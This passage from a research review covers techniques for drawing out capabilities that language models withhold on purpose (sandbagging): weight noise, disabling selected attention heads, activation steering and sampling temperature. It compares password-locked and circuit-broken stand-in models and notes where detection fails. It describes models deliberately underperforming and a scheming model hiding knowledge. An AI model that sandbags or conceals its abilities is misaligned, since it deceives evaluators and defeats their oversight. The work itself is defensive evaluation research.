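In Jang and colleagues' definition of exploration hacking, one of the two signs of latent capability is that a policy with slightly different weights shows the behaviour. Weight noise also tests directly for this sign. Random noise is very unlikely to teach a model mathematics, so a large gain on open-ended problems is good evidence that the skill was already there. If noise produces no gain, the skill may still be hidden by a mechanism that is harder to break than the skill itself.

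### Choosing which parts to disturb

More recent work tries to disturb only the parts of the model involved in withholding. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, November 2026) describes a way to find attention heads whose activity changes when a model underperforms. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position in a text to another.

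Researchers gave four models of 20 to 70 billion parameters the same 400 multiple-choice questions under two instructions, one asking for correct answers and one encouraging wrong answers. They measured how closely the outputs of each pair of attention heads varied together across the questions. They then linked the strongest 25% of pairs and grouped the heads that were closely linked under the honest instruction. When a model underperformed, there were fewer links within these groups. This held for all four models and all four grouping methods, but the drops were small, between 0.3 and 1.7 percentage points. Rewording the honest instruction changed the figure by at most 0.24 points.

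The researchers then switched off the heads that had lost the most links within their group, but only at the last token of the prompt. In all 16 combinations of model and grouping method, this recovered more hidden performance than switching off the same number of random heads did on average. Accuracy under honest instructions fell by at most 1.25 points. The method also made prompting more effective. When instructed to underperform on general knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B scored 20% with worked examples in the prompt and 47% when the researchers also switched off the selected heads.

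In a further version, they used correct demonstrations to train a small adjustment to the selected heads and left the rest of the model unchanged. They compared it with other methods on Mistral models with two kinds of trained lock, a password lock and a "circuit-broken" lock that also changes how the model represents the questions internally. The table gives accuracy after each intervention, for a base model and for one trained to follow instructions:

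| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Weight noise | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
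| Adjusting the selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

Weight noise did far worse here than in the tests by Tice and colleagues. One reason may be that Tice and colleagues report the best of many noisy copies, while Niyigaba and colleagues chose the noise settings on separate questions and averaged five trials. The average is the more useful result for developers who can't check answers, since they have no way to search for the best copy.

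The first two rows show that writing the start of the answer or giving a few worked examples can draw out a skill that a model was trained to withhold. On the password-locked models, both methods did about as well as adjusting the selected heads, and much better than fine-tuning the whole model. On the circuit-broken base model, however, writing the start of the answer gave 60.8%, while worked examples gave 26.8%. A developer who had tried only worked examples would have missed more than half of what the model could do.

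Results can therefore depend as much on the lock as on the method. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, found this with a different technique. They edited a model's internal activations at a single layer, shifting them along one direction towards the values they have when the model answers honestly. They measured the result as

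recovery = (edited accuracy − locked accuracy) / (honest accuracy − locked accuracy)

so that 0 means no change and 1 means full recovery. The edit restored the skill in 28 of 33 runs on models with three types of lock, with a median recovery of 96%. On circuit-broken models it failed at every layer.

Tan and colleagues' edit and Niyigaba and colleagues' choice of heads both require comparing honest answers with deliberate underperformance. In an experiment, the researcher can produce both with an instruction or a password. A developer who suspects a real model of underperforming deliberately may have no prompt that reliably makes it answer honestly. A developer who had such a prompt would already have found the hidden skill.

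### The missing temperature test

No published study appears to have raised the sampling temperature step by step on a model trained to withhold a skill, such as a password-locked model, and measured how much of the skill returned. Greenblatt and colleagues scored their models only with greedy decoding, so their results don't show what the locked models would have produced in 100 or 1,000 samples at any temperature. Reinforcement learning succeeded on some of the locked models, so those models must have sampled some good answers. But these answers could have come from imitating a weaker model that was sometimes right, rather than from the hidden skill.

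Reisizadeh and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they sampled from unlearned models at various temperatures and top-p values, both up to 1. On the TOFU benchmark, top-p mattered more than temperature. With top-p at 0.2, drawing more samples hardly increased leaks, even at a temperature of 1, whereas without a top-p cutoff, answers leaked even at a temperature of 0.2. A top-p of 0.2 is close to greedy decoding because it drops every token but the most likely one whenever that token has a probability of at least 20%. A developer who tests an unlearned model with such a low top-p could wrongly conclude that the knowledge has been removed.

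The leaks at a temperature of 0.2 also suggest that the suppression was shallow. Compared with T = 1, that temperature raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the fifth power. A token 38% as likely as the most likely token at T = 1 becomes about 0.8% as likely, and would come up roughly once in 128 samples. A token 1% as likely at T = 1 would come up once in ten billion. If a single token caused a leak at T = 0.2, it must already have been a close competitor of the most likely token at T = 1.

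The temperature never exceeded 1, so these experiments show how a low temperature hides leaks but do not test whether a high one reveals more than ordinary sampling does. On MUSE-News, temperature and top-p both increased leakage, though top-p again had the larger effect. The models lost little accuracy in either case on the knowledge they were meant to keep, which is unsurprising at temperatures up to 1 but might not hold above that.

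The results of a temperature test on a locked model would depend strongly on the type of question. On a four-option multiple-choice test, where the withheld answer is a single token, a higher temperature would make a model trained to answer wrongly choose more evenly among the options. Its accuracy would rise towards 25% even if it had no hidden knowledge, and this rise could be mistaken for recovered skill.

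Programs and long proofs are much harder to guess, but a high temperature is likely to work less well on them. A model locked to imitate a weaker one may depart from its best answer at many tokens. The gaps in log-odds at those tokens would add up, and a higher temperature would also make junk more likely at every other token. This suggests that raising the temperature would recover little from a deep lock on long answers, though that prediction may not hold for a lock that depends mostly on the opening of an answer.

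### How closely trained stand-ins resemble a model with its own aims

The models in these experiments all stand in for a capable model that withholds a skill for its own reasons, which researchers can't yet study directly. Greenblatt and colleagues list several ways in which password-locked models may be too easy a test. A password lock can be a simple rule, while a model with its own aims might use many features of the situation to decide when to withhold the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the weaker models to imitate the stronger ones, which gave reinforcement learning some successes to learn from, and a real model might not produce any.

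The hidden skill may also have been unusually easy to recover. In most of their experiments, Greenblatt and colleagues trained the strong version of the model specifically on the task before hiding the skill, which may explain why one demonstration could bring it back. They partly tested this with very small models trained on a toy task. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked afterwards. Both eventually recovered the skill, so late locking made recovery easier but didn't fully explain it.

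Jang and colleagues likewise say that their own models' vulnerability to noise and supervised training was to be expected, because narrow fine-tuning had produced the behaviour. If a tendency to withhold developed over a long period of training, it might be spread more widely through the weights and harder to separate from the skill. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that success on stand-in models whose hidden knowledge or skill is easy to elicit is weak evidence about more capable models.

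Taylor and colleagues note that models trained directly to underperform, which serve as stand-ins for the real case, may also be harder to detect than models that come to underperform by accident. A model that works out its own strategy may write down its plan, as Mistral Large did, and a developer can then read it. But such a model might also adapt to the methods used against it, which a model with a fixed rule can't do. Some developers might deliberately lock a model to mislead an auditor, and models locked through training closely resemble that case.

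Sampling has the same limit whatever the reason for a behaviour's low probability. If the probability is one in ten billion, a few thousand samples will miss the behaviour in an unlearned model, a password-locked model or a scheming one. Findings about what happens after a rare success are less certain to carry over to scheming models. An unlearned model that has written the first digit of a price usually finishes the number because it isn't trying to hide it, but a model that aims to hide the price could notice the slip and write a wrong second digit.
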